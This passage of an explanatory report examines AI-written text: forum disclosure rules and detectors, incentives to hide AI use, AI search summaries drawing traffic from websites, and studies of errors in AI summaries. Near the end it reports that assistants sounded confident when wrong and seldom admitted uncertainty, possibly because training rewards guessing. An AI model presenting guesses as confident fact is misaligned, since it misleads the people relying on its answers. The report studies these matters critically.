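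Labels that give only a post's origin do little to stop misinformation from spreading. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports research in which such labels lowered belief in misleading posts but hardly changed whether people intended to engage with them. Labels warning of harm did more to discourage sharing.

### What two forums will publish

Forum moderators can block a text before any reader sees it. Much of the debate on AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Both forums have rewritten their rules on AI text.

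| Rule | What authors must do | What happens to AI text |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2025 | Check, edit and vouch for all of it | Moderators reject it from first-time writers |
| LessWrong, 2026 | Put it in a marked block that names the model | Software rejects posts with too much AI text outside a block |
| EA Forum, until 3 July 2026 | Disclose it at the top of the post | Moderators move poor posts off the front page |
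| EA Forum, since 3 July 2026 | Nothing | Software labels the post, and moderators move poor posts off the front page |

In its 2025 rule, LessWrong asked established authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word essay. They had to verify and understand everything they included, and the result could not have the typical style of an AI assistant. Text in a labelled, collapsible section was exempt from the quality standard if the post made sense without it.

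The moderators later admitted that the condition on style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. LessWrong's 2026 rule therefore treats any text that a model wrote or substantially edited as AI output, even if a person then revised it, and requires it to go in marked blocks. Authors may use a model for light editing or research. An AI-text detector automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold at the same time and extended the check to established authors. This check rejected Panickssery's collection of prompts.

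The moderators based the new rule on TsviBT's testimony argument, but without the disputed premise that models don't think. They think it is enough that somebody else produced the text. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author may reread the sentence and discover that they aren't. The moderators think a model's edits cause the same problem, because the edits add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, often without the author noticing.

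In NickLaing's thread on the EA Forum, Evander H. posted a comment, openly drafted with Claude, that called AI "just an efficiency tool" and words a "delivery mechanism". NickLaing asked whether Evander really believed that. Evander replied without AI, agreed there were tradeoffs, and added, "I was wrong and influenced by Claude!"

The best-known objection to the LessWrong rule came from Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models. Nanda often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. As Nanda read the rule, several popular posts written with AI help would have had to go in blocks, which readers would take as a sign of "slop" to skip. Nanda would have broken the rule or published elsewhere, and proposed that authors instead choose a tag showing how much AI they had used, or declare that they stood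 by a post as if they had written every word.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, answered that a "50% AI written" tag would not show readers which statements were the author's own. Models make up experiences, such as having found a result surprising, and readers could not tell these from real ones. Habryka did not trust authors to judge whether they stood behind a text, because even some with long records on the site had got this wrong. But Habryka said that transcribing dictation and lightly editing the transcript was fine. Another moderator reported that all four posts Nanda had listed scored zero on the site's detector.

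Nanda's posts were therefore safe, but the exchange shows that the written rule does not settle which texts are acceptable. A cautious author who follows its wording may put a dictated essay in a block or not publish it, while a bolder author publishes the same essay outside a block and passes the detector. One moderator, by contrast, worried more than Habryka about AI text harming the site's culture, and wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that readers would not mistake them for the main text. Several readers had not noticed where the block in the announcement began or ended, and one nearly accused the moderators of breaking their own rule. The designers had deliberately made the block subtle. They face the same difficulty as social media platforms, since readers learn nothing from a label they overlook and may skip the text if they notice it.

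The EA Forum (2026) decided to require disclosure of AI text and let readers choose whether to read it. Its moderators argue that a ban would exclude writers who use AI to help express their ideas, and that some readers don't mind AI text. They required disclosure because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, which wasted readers' time.

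Disclosure failed in two ways. Some authors who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary notices. Others posted low-effort AI text with a notice in which they claimed to have substantially edited it. The moderators had been checking doubtful cases with Pangram and found it "remarkably accurate", so since 3 July 2026 the site has scanned every post. It labels posts "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves them unlabelled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some lightly assisted posts go unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label.

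Readers had complained that notices at the top of posts were tedious and implied that using AI was shameful. One argued that authors might choose worse ways of working to avoid adding a notice. The policy's author confirmed that it was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome. The new labels remove the tedium, but they don't resolve another member's objection that a rule about wording misses the worst uses of AI. A post gets a label if its author checked every claim but let a model write the sentences, but not if the author accepted a chatbot's faulty research and rewrote it by hand.

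Neither forum's announcement includes figures on how labelled posts do with readers. The available evidence on karma, the score from readers' votes, is anecdotal. Under the 2025 rule, one LessWrong user compared two of their own comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one written without it had 1. NickLaing, however, challenged EA Forum members to find one excellent post that was more than half AI-written, and doubted that they could.

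### When concealment pays

A penalty for disclosing AI use gives writers a reason to hide it. Suppose 100 people would read a post if they thought a person wrote it. If the author discloses that AI helped, 60 read it. If the author hides the AI use, all 100 read it, but only 20 do if someone exposes it. These numbers are invented, but their order fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust falls further when someone else reveals a person's AI use than when the person discloses it.

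If *p* is the chance of exposure, an author who hides AI use keeps on average

100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p* readers.

This is more than 60 when *p* is below one half. In general, if a post that discloses AI use keeps *D* readers out of 100 and one whose hidden AI use is exposed keeps *E*, hiding AI use keeps more readers on average when *p* is below (100 − *D*) ÷ (100 − *E*).

| Readers left after disclosure | Readers left after exposure | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
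|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 50% |
| 60 | 0 | 40% |
| 93 | 20 | 9% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% |

The third row uses a penalty of 7%, like the one on TikTok. At that level, hiding AI use is worthwhile only if exposure is unlikely, so authors would be more honest if readers reacted more mildly. In the last row, readers treat an exposed author no worse than an honest one, so authors lose nothing by trying to hide AI use. Punishing exposed authors more harshly makes hiding less attractive, but it also hurts falsely accused writers, who lose the same 80 readers even though they had nothing to disclose.

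The calculation treats each post separately, which makes hiding AI use look safer than it is for a regular author. With a 5% chance of exposure per post, an author who hides it in ten posts has a 40% chance of being caught at least once, and readers may then abandon the other nine. The calculation also leaves out the many people who disclose AI use because they think it is right.

Few newspaper writers seem to disclose their use of AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed any AI use. Of the 200 newspapers concerned, 186 had no public policy on AI, so many of the writers may not have known that anyone expected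 them to disclose it. Two newspapers banned AI use. One of them, the student-run Michigan Daily, warns that editors can fire staff who use AI to produce content, which gives staff who have already done so a strong reason not to disclose it. Pangram cannot show how a writer used AI, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

Automatic labels make exposure nearly certain for any text that the detector recognises as AI-written, so an author on the EA Forum gains nothing by not disclosing AI use in such a post. Authors can still gain by disguising the text until the detector misses it, but those most willing to do this probably don't have the most to say.

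### What people think writers should disclose

Readers are more likely than writers to think that AI use needs to be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people in the United States a short description of AI-assisted writing and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's role. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine themselves as either the reader or the writer. The odds of finding disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower for writers. For example, if 80% of readers found it necessary, about 45% of writers would. Because the roles were assigned at random, the gap comes from the role and not from differences between people who write and people who read.

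Participants were more likely to want disclosure when the writer could not have produced similar work without AI, and when the AI's text went into the final version with few changes. Readers wanted disclosure less when the writer had steered the model towards a clear goal, but writers, if anything, wanted it more. The purpose of the text, whether a job application, a tutorial or a story, made no clear difference.

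The writer's effort didn't affect whether readers wanted to know about AI use either. This is surprising, because effort mattered a great deal to viewers in the TikTok research. People may respond more warmly to a creator who worked hard and still think they have a right to know about the AI. If so, the time LessWrong asked authors to spend in 2025 was a poor guide to what readers want to know. Its 2026 rule and the EA Forum's labels are better guides, because they depend on how much of the wording came from a model. But a detector can't show whether the writer could have done the work alone.

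### Explaining the work on video

An organisation could ask an author to show that they understand a text, instead of asking how it was written. For example, a scientific conference could let authors use AI freely but require a video with each paper in which one of them explains the work. Authors would then have much less reason to hide AI use, because admitting it would carry no penalty and disguising the text would not help them explain the work.

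A video of an author explaining the work is harder to fake than a sentence claiming that the author has checked everything, but an author could still rehearse a script that a model wrote, and a viewer cannot interrupt a recording to ask why a step follows. A video requirement would also suit some kinds of writing better than others. Researchers who have spent months on a proof can spare an hour to explain it, but few people would record a video for a forum post, and few readers would watch one before deciding whether to open the post.

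## What an AI summary replaces

People use AI summaries to decide whether to read a text, to help them while they read it, and to avoid reading it. Many will read a chatbot's short summary of a forum post to find out whether the post is worth opening. Some then open it, and others feel that they already have what they needed.

### One report and three readers

Suppose that an official inquiry publishes a 140-page report on a flood in a small town, and that three people ask a chatbot to summarise it. Each gets the same (invented) summary:

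> The river came over the east wall at 3 a.m. on 9 January and flooded 212 homes. The alarm did not sound because its battery was flat. The inquiry recommends a higher east wall and monthly alarm tests, and rejects a new reservoir as too expensive. Homes on Mill Lane will remain at risk until builders finish the wall in 2029.

An engineer who maintains flood alarms in another town notices the flat battery in the summary and turns to the chapter on the alarm. A councillor who has to vote on the wall reads all 140 pages of the report, and returns to the summary whenever the purpose of a chapter on rainfall seems unclear. A resident of Mill Lane reads only the summary.

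Suppose the summary has left out one of the inquiry's warnings, that a higher east wall would push water towards the west bank.

| Reader | Use | What the summary replaces | Effect of the missing warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Deciding whether to read | A look at the contents page and the inquiry's own opening summary | None, though a missing line about the alarm would have kept the engineer from opening the report |
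| Councillor | Help with reading | Very little | The councillor finds the warning in the report before voting |
| Resident | Avoiding reading | The report, or whatever the resident would have read instead | The resident never learns of it |

The uses of AI summaries differ only in what the reader does next, which may not be what the reader planned. Someone who asks for a summary to choose what to read properly, as the schoolteacher Fearn does, may be satisfied with it and stop there.

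A resident who asks a chatbot to summarize a 140-page inquiry report was probably never going to read it. If the resident would otherwise have read the local newspaper's account, the summary replaced that article. If the resident would have read nothing, the summary replaced no reading and left the resident better informed. To find out what summaries replace, researchers therefore need to compare people who see them with similar people who don't.

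In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared how people choose what to read with and without an AI summary. They asked 30 social scientists and social science students to search a catalogue of about 250,000 publications and bookmark anything relevant. Each participant did this twice, for up to ten minutes, once with the ordinary results page and once with an AI-written paragraph about the top five results added above it.

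Participants opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it. They rated the search as slightly less work and slightly more satisfying with the summary. These differences could all be due to chance, and 30 people are too few to reveal a small effect. Fifteen participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference. One liked having a starting point but said "it didn't decrease my job at all". Another found the summary redundant because they would have checked it anyway.

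These participants were looking for sources, so they could not finish their task with a summary alone. People who search the wider web often want an answer, and may have no reason to open a page once they have it. Even people who want sources open fewer of them when they have good descriptions. Schott and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1998 in which short extracts, matched to the person's search and shown under each result, reduced the need to open whole documents. Most of the visits lost this way are ones the reader would have regretted.

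### Why readers accept a summary they asked for

Someone who refuses to read a memo that a colleague wrote with a chatbot may still ask a chatbot to summarize a flood report. There are several possible explanations, and each suggests how that person would react if a colleague sent an unrequested AI summary of the report.

A reader who asks an AI for a summary chooses the question. The resident can ask what the inquiry found about Mill Lane and skip the rainfall. A colleague has to guess what the reader wants to know, although some colleagues guess well. If a colleague sent the engineer a summary of only the alarm chapter, with a note explaining why, it might be more useful than an AI's answer to a vague question from the engineer. Choosing the question seems to matter only because it usually makes the summary fit the reader's needs.

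Readers may also mind AI text less when nobody falsely claims to have written it. A person who requests a summary knows that a model wrote it, and the members of the inquiry still answer for the findings, so the testimony argument applies less to the summary than to a memo. By this explanation, a colleague's unrequested summary is acceptable if it comes with the note "Claude's summary, I haven't read the report", but not if the colleague presents it as their own reading. Schilke and Reimann's experiments fit this explanation, since people trusted an AI system working alone more than a person who admitted to using one. But labeling a summary as AI-written would not make it worth reading to somebody with no interest in floods.

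People request summaries to save themselves time, which explains that case better. An unrequested summary also saves time for the councillor, who would otherwise have to start the report without a guide, but for most other people it is one more message to read.

Finally, a reader can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. Someone who suspects that the wall will cause trouble elsewhere can ask about the west bank. One of Schott and colleagues' participants wanted to be able to ask of a paper, "does it mention this?" Someone who receives a pasted summary without the report can ask only the colleague who sent it, who may know nothing beyond the summary.

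Google's search page offers a partial test of these explanations, since people who see an AI Overview typed a question but did not ask for a summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 American adults to install a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

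Participants then rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they could find things. The groups with and without Overviews gave almost identical ratings, according to the marketing news site PPC Land's account of the June 2026 revision. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. So most people don't seem to resent a summary they didn't ask for, as long as the ordinary results are still underneath it.

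People sent to AI Mode gave lower ratings than people using ordinary Google, by 1.14 points for satisfaction, 1.15 for quality and 0.87 for ease, on five-point scales where the ordinary Google group averaged about 4. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the true drop in ratings may be larger.

AI Mode's users typed their own questions, could ask as many follow-ups as they liked, and got answers that nobody claimed to have written, but this evidently wasn't enough to make them welcome AI answers. The explanations that fit best are that participants couldn't choose when to use AI, and that AI Mode probably slowed their searches for a particular website, which made up 18% of searches in the experiment. Some participants may just have disliked an unfamiliar page. People who request a summary have decided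 for themselves that a short version will do, but a colleague who sends one unasked makes that decision for them.

### Fewer visits to sources

Agarwal and Sen designed their experiment mainly to measure clicks. In their revised results, participants clicked on unpaid links to other websites 39.8% less often when Google showed an Overview, and the average fell from 0.62 clicks per search to 0.37. The share of searches that ended without such a click rose by 34.5%, from 54% to 73%. For searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should have if the extension had no other effect.

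The loss across all searches is smaller, because Overviews appeared on only about 41% of them. Participants who used Google as usual made about 53 clicks per 100 searches. Without Overviews, the 41 affected searches would have produced about ten more clicks, bringing the total to about 63. By this calculation, Overviews reduced clicks to websites by roughly one in six. That share will grow if Overviews become more common. According to figures quoted in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), they appeared on 43% of American searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

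The Overviews in the experiment seem to have replaced ordinary visits, including many in which people would have read the page. Participants with and without Overviews spent about as long on the pages they opened, and were equally likely to go back to the results or to leave within ten seconds without doing anything. If people had mainly used Overviews to decide which pages to skip, the lost visits should have been the ones in which they glanced at a page and left, and the average remaining visit should have been longer. However, time spent on a page is hard to measure accurately, and somebody who would have stayed for a minute to find one date has not missed much.

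Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Removing an Overview that appeared lower made no measurable difference. Google may put Overviews lower for searches they answer less well, so this doesn't prove that moving Overviews down would bring the clicks back. The effect was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. For searches aimed at buying something or reaching a particular site, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

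The unchanged ratings show that any benefit from Overviews was too small for people to notice when it disappeared, but not that Overviews are useless. Each participant made about 88 searches in the two weeks, about 36 of which would have triggered an Overview, and then rated Google as a whole. A person who saved a few seconds on each of those 36 searches might well give the same rating.

All the participants were American, used Chrome on a computer and had agreed to let researchers record their browsing, so the effect may differ on phones or in other countries. But Liu reports that a second randomised experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%. Most earlier evidence came from comparing searches with and without a summary. In a Pew Research Center study of almost 70,000 searches in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary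 and 15% of those without. Some of that gap could come from differences in the kinds of question that trigger summaries, which random assignment rules out.

### Wikipedia's search traffic

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) looked for the effect of Google's AI Overviews in traffic to the whole of Wikipedia over eight months, whereas an experiment with volunteers lasts two weeks and covers a thousand people. Google introduced Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but began introducing them in the European Union only in early 2025. If Overviews take readers from Wikipedia, its English edition should have lost more visitors from search engines in 2024 than its German and French editions.

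Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 530,000 with their French versions. Search traffic fell in all three languages after May, but the English articles lost 5.45% more than the German ones and 4.82% more than the French ones. That amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

This fall is much smaller than the 39.8% in the experiment, partly because it covers all visits from search engines, most of which involved no Overview. American readers account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, so if the whole loss came from them, it would be about 13% of their visits. Google also showed Overviews on far fewer searches in 2024 than in 2026.

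The comparison works only if English, German and French traffic would have changed in step without Overviews. Before May 2024 they moved together closely, but not perfectly. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the result holds if the later drift between English and the other language was no more than 40% of the largest earlier drift for German, or 35% for French. Faster adoption of chatbots by English speakers, for example, could have caused a larger drift. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.53%, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the language chosen. The evidence that traffic fell is stronger, since every comparison shows a fall and the experiments agree.

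Some sites may gain from Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after Overviews began to draw on them. Unlike Wikipedia, Reddit seldom ranked near the top of ordinary results for many searches, but it is one of the sources that Overviews cite most, so it had less to lose and more to gain.

### What writers lose

A lost visit usually means lost income, because many websites depend on advertising. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a 2026 audit of 55,393 searches, found that well over half of the pages that Overviews cite carry display adverts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site earning about $9 to $31 per thousand page views would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month if it lost as many page views as Wikipedia did. Publishers also lose the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber or a regular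 reader.

Links inside the summary make up for few of the lost visits to websites. Agarwal and Sen found that these links generated about 8% of clicks. Chatbots send even fewer readers to websites. Liu cites a study in which people followed a link to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

Publishers report larger losses than the Wikipedia study suggests, but they cannot tell how much of the loss summaries caused. In one of the latest reports, Ziff Davis, a large media company, said its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026). Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. More than two of those three years came before Google launched Overviews for all American users.

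Small sites seem to be the most at risk of losing traffic. The same UCLA article describes research by Padilla, Lam and colleagues on 2,041 people who began using chatbots in the tools' first year. For about five months they searched the web as much as before, and then their searches fell by 21.7%. They asked search engines fewer questions but still used them to find particular websites. Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to the millions of small sites that make up the bottom quarter of all web traffic fell by 41.8%. Unlike a well-known newspaper, which readers look up by name, a hobbyist's page about frozen pipes depends on people searching for an answer.

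People who use summaries depend on these writers too, because an Overview draws on pages that somebody has to research and keep up to date. If the writers lose readers and income, some will stop, and the model will have less to summarise. This is plausible, but most of the evidence covers only the loss of visits. The clearest sign that people also write less comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that people took part less and asked fewer questions there after ChatGPT appeared. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but its volunteers have less reason to maintain articles that fewer people visit.

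Aversion to AI-written text does little to protect human writers from this loss. A reader who closes any page that sounds machine-written may still get an answer from an AI Overview and never visit the carefully written page it drew on.

### Google's reply

Google argues that Overviews help websites as well as users by making searching easier, so that people search more and reach more relevant pages through the links. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were "relatively stable" and blamed reports of decline on "flawed methodologies". She has also described clicks from Overviews as higher quality.

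The experiment contradicts part of this reply. Participants with Overviews did not search more, and they were no more engaged with the pages they opened. But the total could still be stable if more people use Google or ask it more questions for other reasons, and a stable total could hide large losses for some sites. Only Google has the figures to settle this. Radsch (2026) complains in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Google made its claims without publishing evidence or allowing an independent audit. Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and discussed Agarwal and Sen's paper at a seminar.

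In December 2026, Google began giving website owners more data, including how often people click on a site's links within AI features. Google reported that half of the sites that appear in those features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of sites and found that this was not true of most of them, although they were not a representative sample. The click-through rate also doesn't show whether AI Overviews reduce visits to a site, which is the publishers' complaint. If 100 people see an Overview and five click on a site's link in it, the site's rate is 5%, whether the other 95 would have ignored the site anyway or 20 of them would have visited it if Google had shown only links.

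Publishers also objected because, until 2026, a site could keep its content out of Overviews only by giving up traffic from ordinary search. After an order from Britain's competition regulator in June 2026, Google added a setting that removes a site from its AI features, and made it available to all websites on 31 August. Google says that using the setting does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search.

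Almost no site seems to have left Overviews. Liu studied sites that had already blocked AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and so had shown some wish to keep their content from AI. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred its use from citations. A week after the setting opened to everyone, Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites, and Liu found no sign of many sites leaving later, up to mid-November. Liu concludes that the threat of losing search traffic was not what had kept most sites in.

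A site that opts out of Google's AI Overviews on its own loses its links there, but the Overviews still appear. Suppose ten websites explain how to thaw a frozen pipe, and the Overview cites three of them. If one of the three opts out, it gets fewer visitors, while Google can cite another site and most searchers still get their answer without clicking on anything. If all ten opted out together, Google would have much less to summarise and people might click on the sites again, but no site has a reason to go first. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to measure how many clicks it would lose. The site estimated the loss at about a fifth of its clicks from Google, perhaps partly offset by more clicks on its ordinary listings.

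Liu therefore thinks that payment, clearer attribution or collective bargaining would do more for publishers than the right to leave. Agarwal and Sen warn that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences with Google, but smaller ones lack the bargaining power. They add that the money would not replace the regular readers publishers might have gained from visits.

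## What AI summaries get wrong

A summary can mislead people who read it in place of the page, even if every sentence in it is true. The chatbot's summary of the flood report, for example, left out the warning that a higher wall would push water towards the west bank.

### Five kinds of error

An AI summary can add something that isn't in the source, leave out a qualification, state a finding more broadly than the source does, shift the emphasis or tone, or credit a statement to the wrong person. The table gives a real example of each. The overgeneralised drug trial finding comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The missing qualification comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The other three examples come from *News Integrity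 in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

| Error | The source | The AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Articles with no such statement from Birmingham City Council | A quotation from a council spokesperson |
| Omitted qualification | Rules that differ between the four nations of the UK | One nation's rules, as if they applied everywhere |
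| Overgeneralisation | A weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Shifted tone | A union leader attacks "savage pay cuts" | The union leader objects to "drastic pay reductions" |
| Wrong attribution | Ukraine's economy minister calls a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | President Zelensky calls it that |

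These kinds of error overlap. The dulaglutide summary is too broad because the model dropped the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo. The AI put the softened pay complaint in quotation marks, so it also invented a quotation.

A reader can catch an invented quotation in a minute by following the link and searching the article for it. A missing qualification is much harder to catch because nothing in the summary shows that something was left out.

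### Checking a summary against its source

Researchers used to score summaries mainly by counting the words they shared with a human-written summary of the same text. This method misses serious errors. For example, "The wall will not protect Mill Lane" shares nearly all its words with "The wall will protect Mill Lane" but means the opposite. An early large study by Maynez and colleagues, described in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), found invented content in over 30% of generated summaries and no correlation between word-overlap scores and faithfulness to the source text.

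Most tests of faithfulness now split a summary into sentences or smaller claims and check each one against the source. Usually, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary count as unfaithful. Both people and language models do this checking.

People don't seem to apply the strict rule consistently. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models separately judge every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 if the sentence scores are averaged. In two of the collections, the human verdicts followed the average more closely than the strict rule, whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

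Zhang and colleagues then picked out the summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator checked up to 25 of them from each collection and agreed with the models about at least half of the flagged sentences, and about 79% in the collection where the share was 40%. At that rate, perhaps three in ten of the passed summaries in that collection contained an error. Tests that rely on one human verdict per summary may therefore make AI summaries look more faithful than they are.

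Even a perfect check of every sentence would miss omissions. "There was a flood" is a completely faithful summary of the inquiry's 140 pages.

### Shortening a text and finding its point

Werdmuller, who writes about the internet and the media, quotes Gerben Wierda's complaint that ChatGPT doesn't summarise a text but "instead shortens the text". Suppose the flood inquiry spends forty pages on rainfall, thirty on the history of the wall and one paragraph on the west bank. Someone who shortens the report will give most of the space to rainfall and the wall, and may drop the west bank altogether. A summary for a councillor about to vote on the wall might put the west bank first, because it would focus on what the councillor needs to know to decide.

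Finding the point therefore depends on who is reading and why, and a model often doesn't have that information. A councillor who asks "What in this report would be a reason to vote against the wall?" is more likely to learn about the west bank than one who types "summarise this".

There is some evidence for Wierda's description. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The sources were Chinese fiction, science articles, sets of news stories, recorded academic talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. For all five, the models kept closer to the original order and condensed the material less than the human writers, who were more willing to rearrange it to suit an argument or a story. But a summary can follow the order of its source and still contain the main point,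 so this doesn't prove that the models missed it.

### Answers to news questions

In the EBU and BBC's test, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They worked in 14 languages and asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

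*News Integrity in AI Assistants* found at least one significant problem in 45% of four AI assistants' answers to news questions. The most common was sourcing (31%), such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. People often mistake the 45% for the share of answers that were false. Gemini raised the total greatly, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers against 15 to 24% for the others. The four assistants were about equally accurate.

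Many errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The assistants did worst on questions about changing events. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

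The assistants had to find and combine sources as well as condense them. Someone who pastes a single article into a chatbot avoids wrong links and out-of-date pages, so the 45% overstates the risk for that reader. Quotation errors matter more to them. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations.

The EBU and BBC also complain that the assistants sounded confident when they were wrong and refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. The broadcasters cite OpenAI researchers who think that models are rewarded in training and testing for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty.

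The earlier test, run in December 2024, allows a rough comparison over six months. Among answers that the BBC's own journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance because the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second. The assistants may have improved more than these figures suggest, since the first test used mostly paid versions and the second used free ones.

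The EBU seems not to have updated its figures. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, which by then described models about a year old. Two other tests cover 2026, but neither repeats the broadcasters' questions.

Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around sensitive topics such as voter ID and asylum support. But some chatbots gave outdated rules or figures as current, and several ignored the differences between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Someone in Scotland could follow a confident answer about a benefit and apply under the wrong rules.

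In the other test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A reader checking a rumour may therefore be better off asking a chatbot than relying on the summary at the top of a search page.

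### Research findings made broader

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of research papers from ten models released between 2023 and early 2025. Most summarised one of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. The researchers looked for summaries that turned a finding about certain patients into a claim about patients in general, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. They called a text generalised if its conclusion contained a general claim, a present-tense result or a recommendation.

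In the original medical abstracts, 20% of conclusions were already generalised. The table shows the share in summaries of the same 100 abstracts by four of the newer models. One prompt asked for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
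| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models worse and, across the whole experiment, roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. Setting the models to choose words with as little randomness as possible lowered those odds by 76%, although most chatbot apps don't offer that setting.

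The standard for overgeneralisation is strict. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat, and the summary's statement that coffee "does not" significantly increase it counts as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would understand both sentences the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, so the 65% for ChatGPT-4o is not the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor. The dulaglutide summary might mislead one, because it presents the drug as safe and effective for young people with type 2 diabetes in general.

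The errors also mostly made conclusions broader. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical conclusions and narrowed 3. These errors would not average out over many summaries, so a reader of ChatGPT-4o's summaries would come away thinking that medical research was more settled than it is.

### Newer models

Vectara publishes a ranking of models by how often their summaries stray from the source, and it sells software for detecting such errors. Late in 2025 it replaced its 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and more technical. Each model has to summarise every article using only its text. A separate detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as unfaithful.

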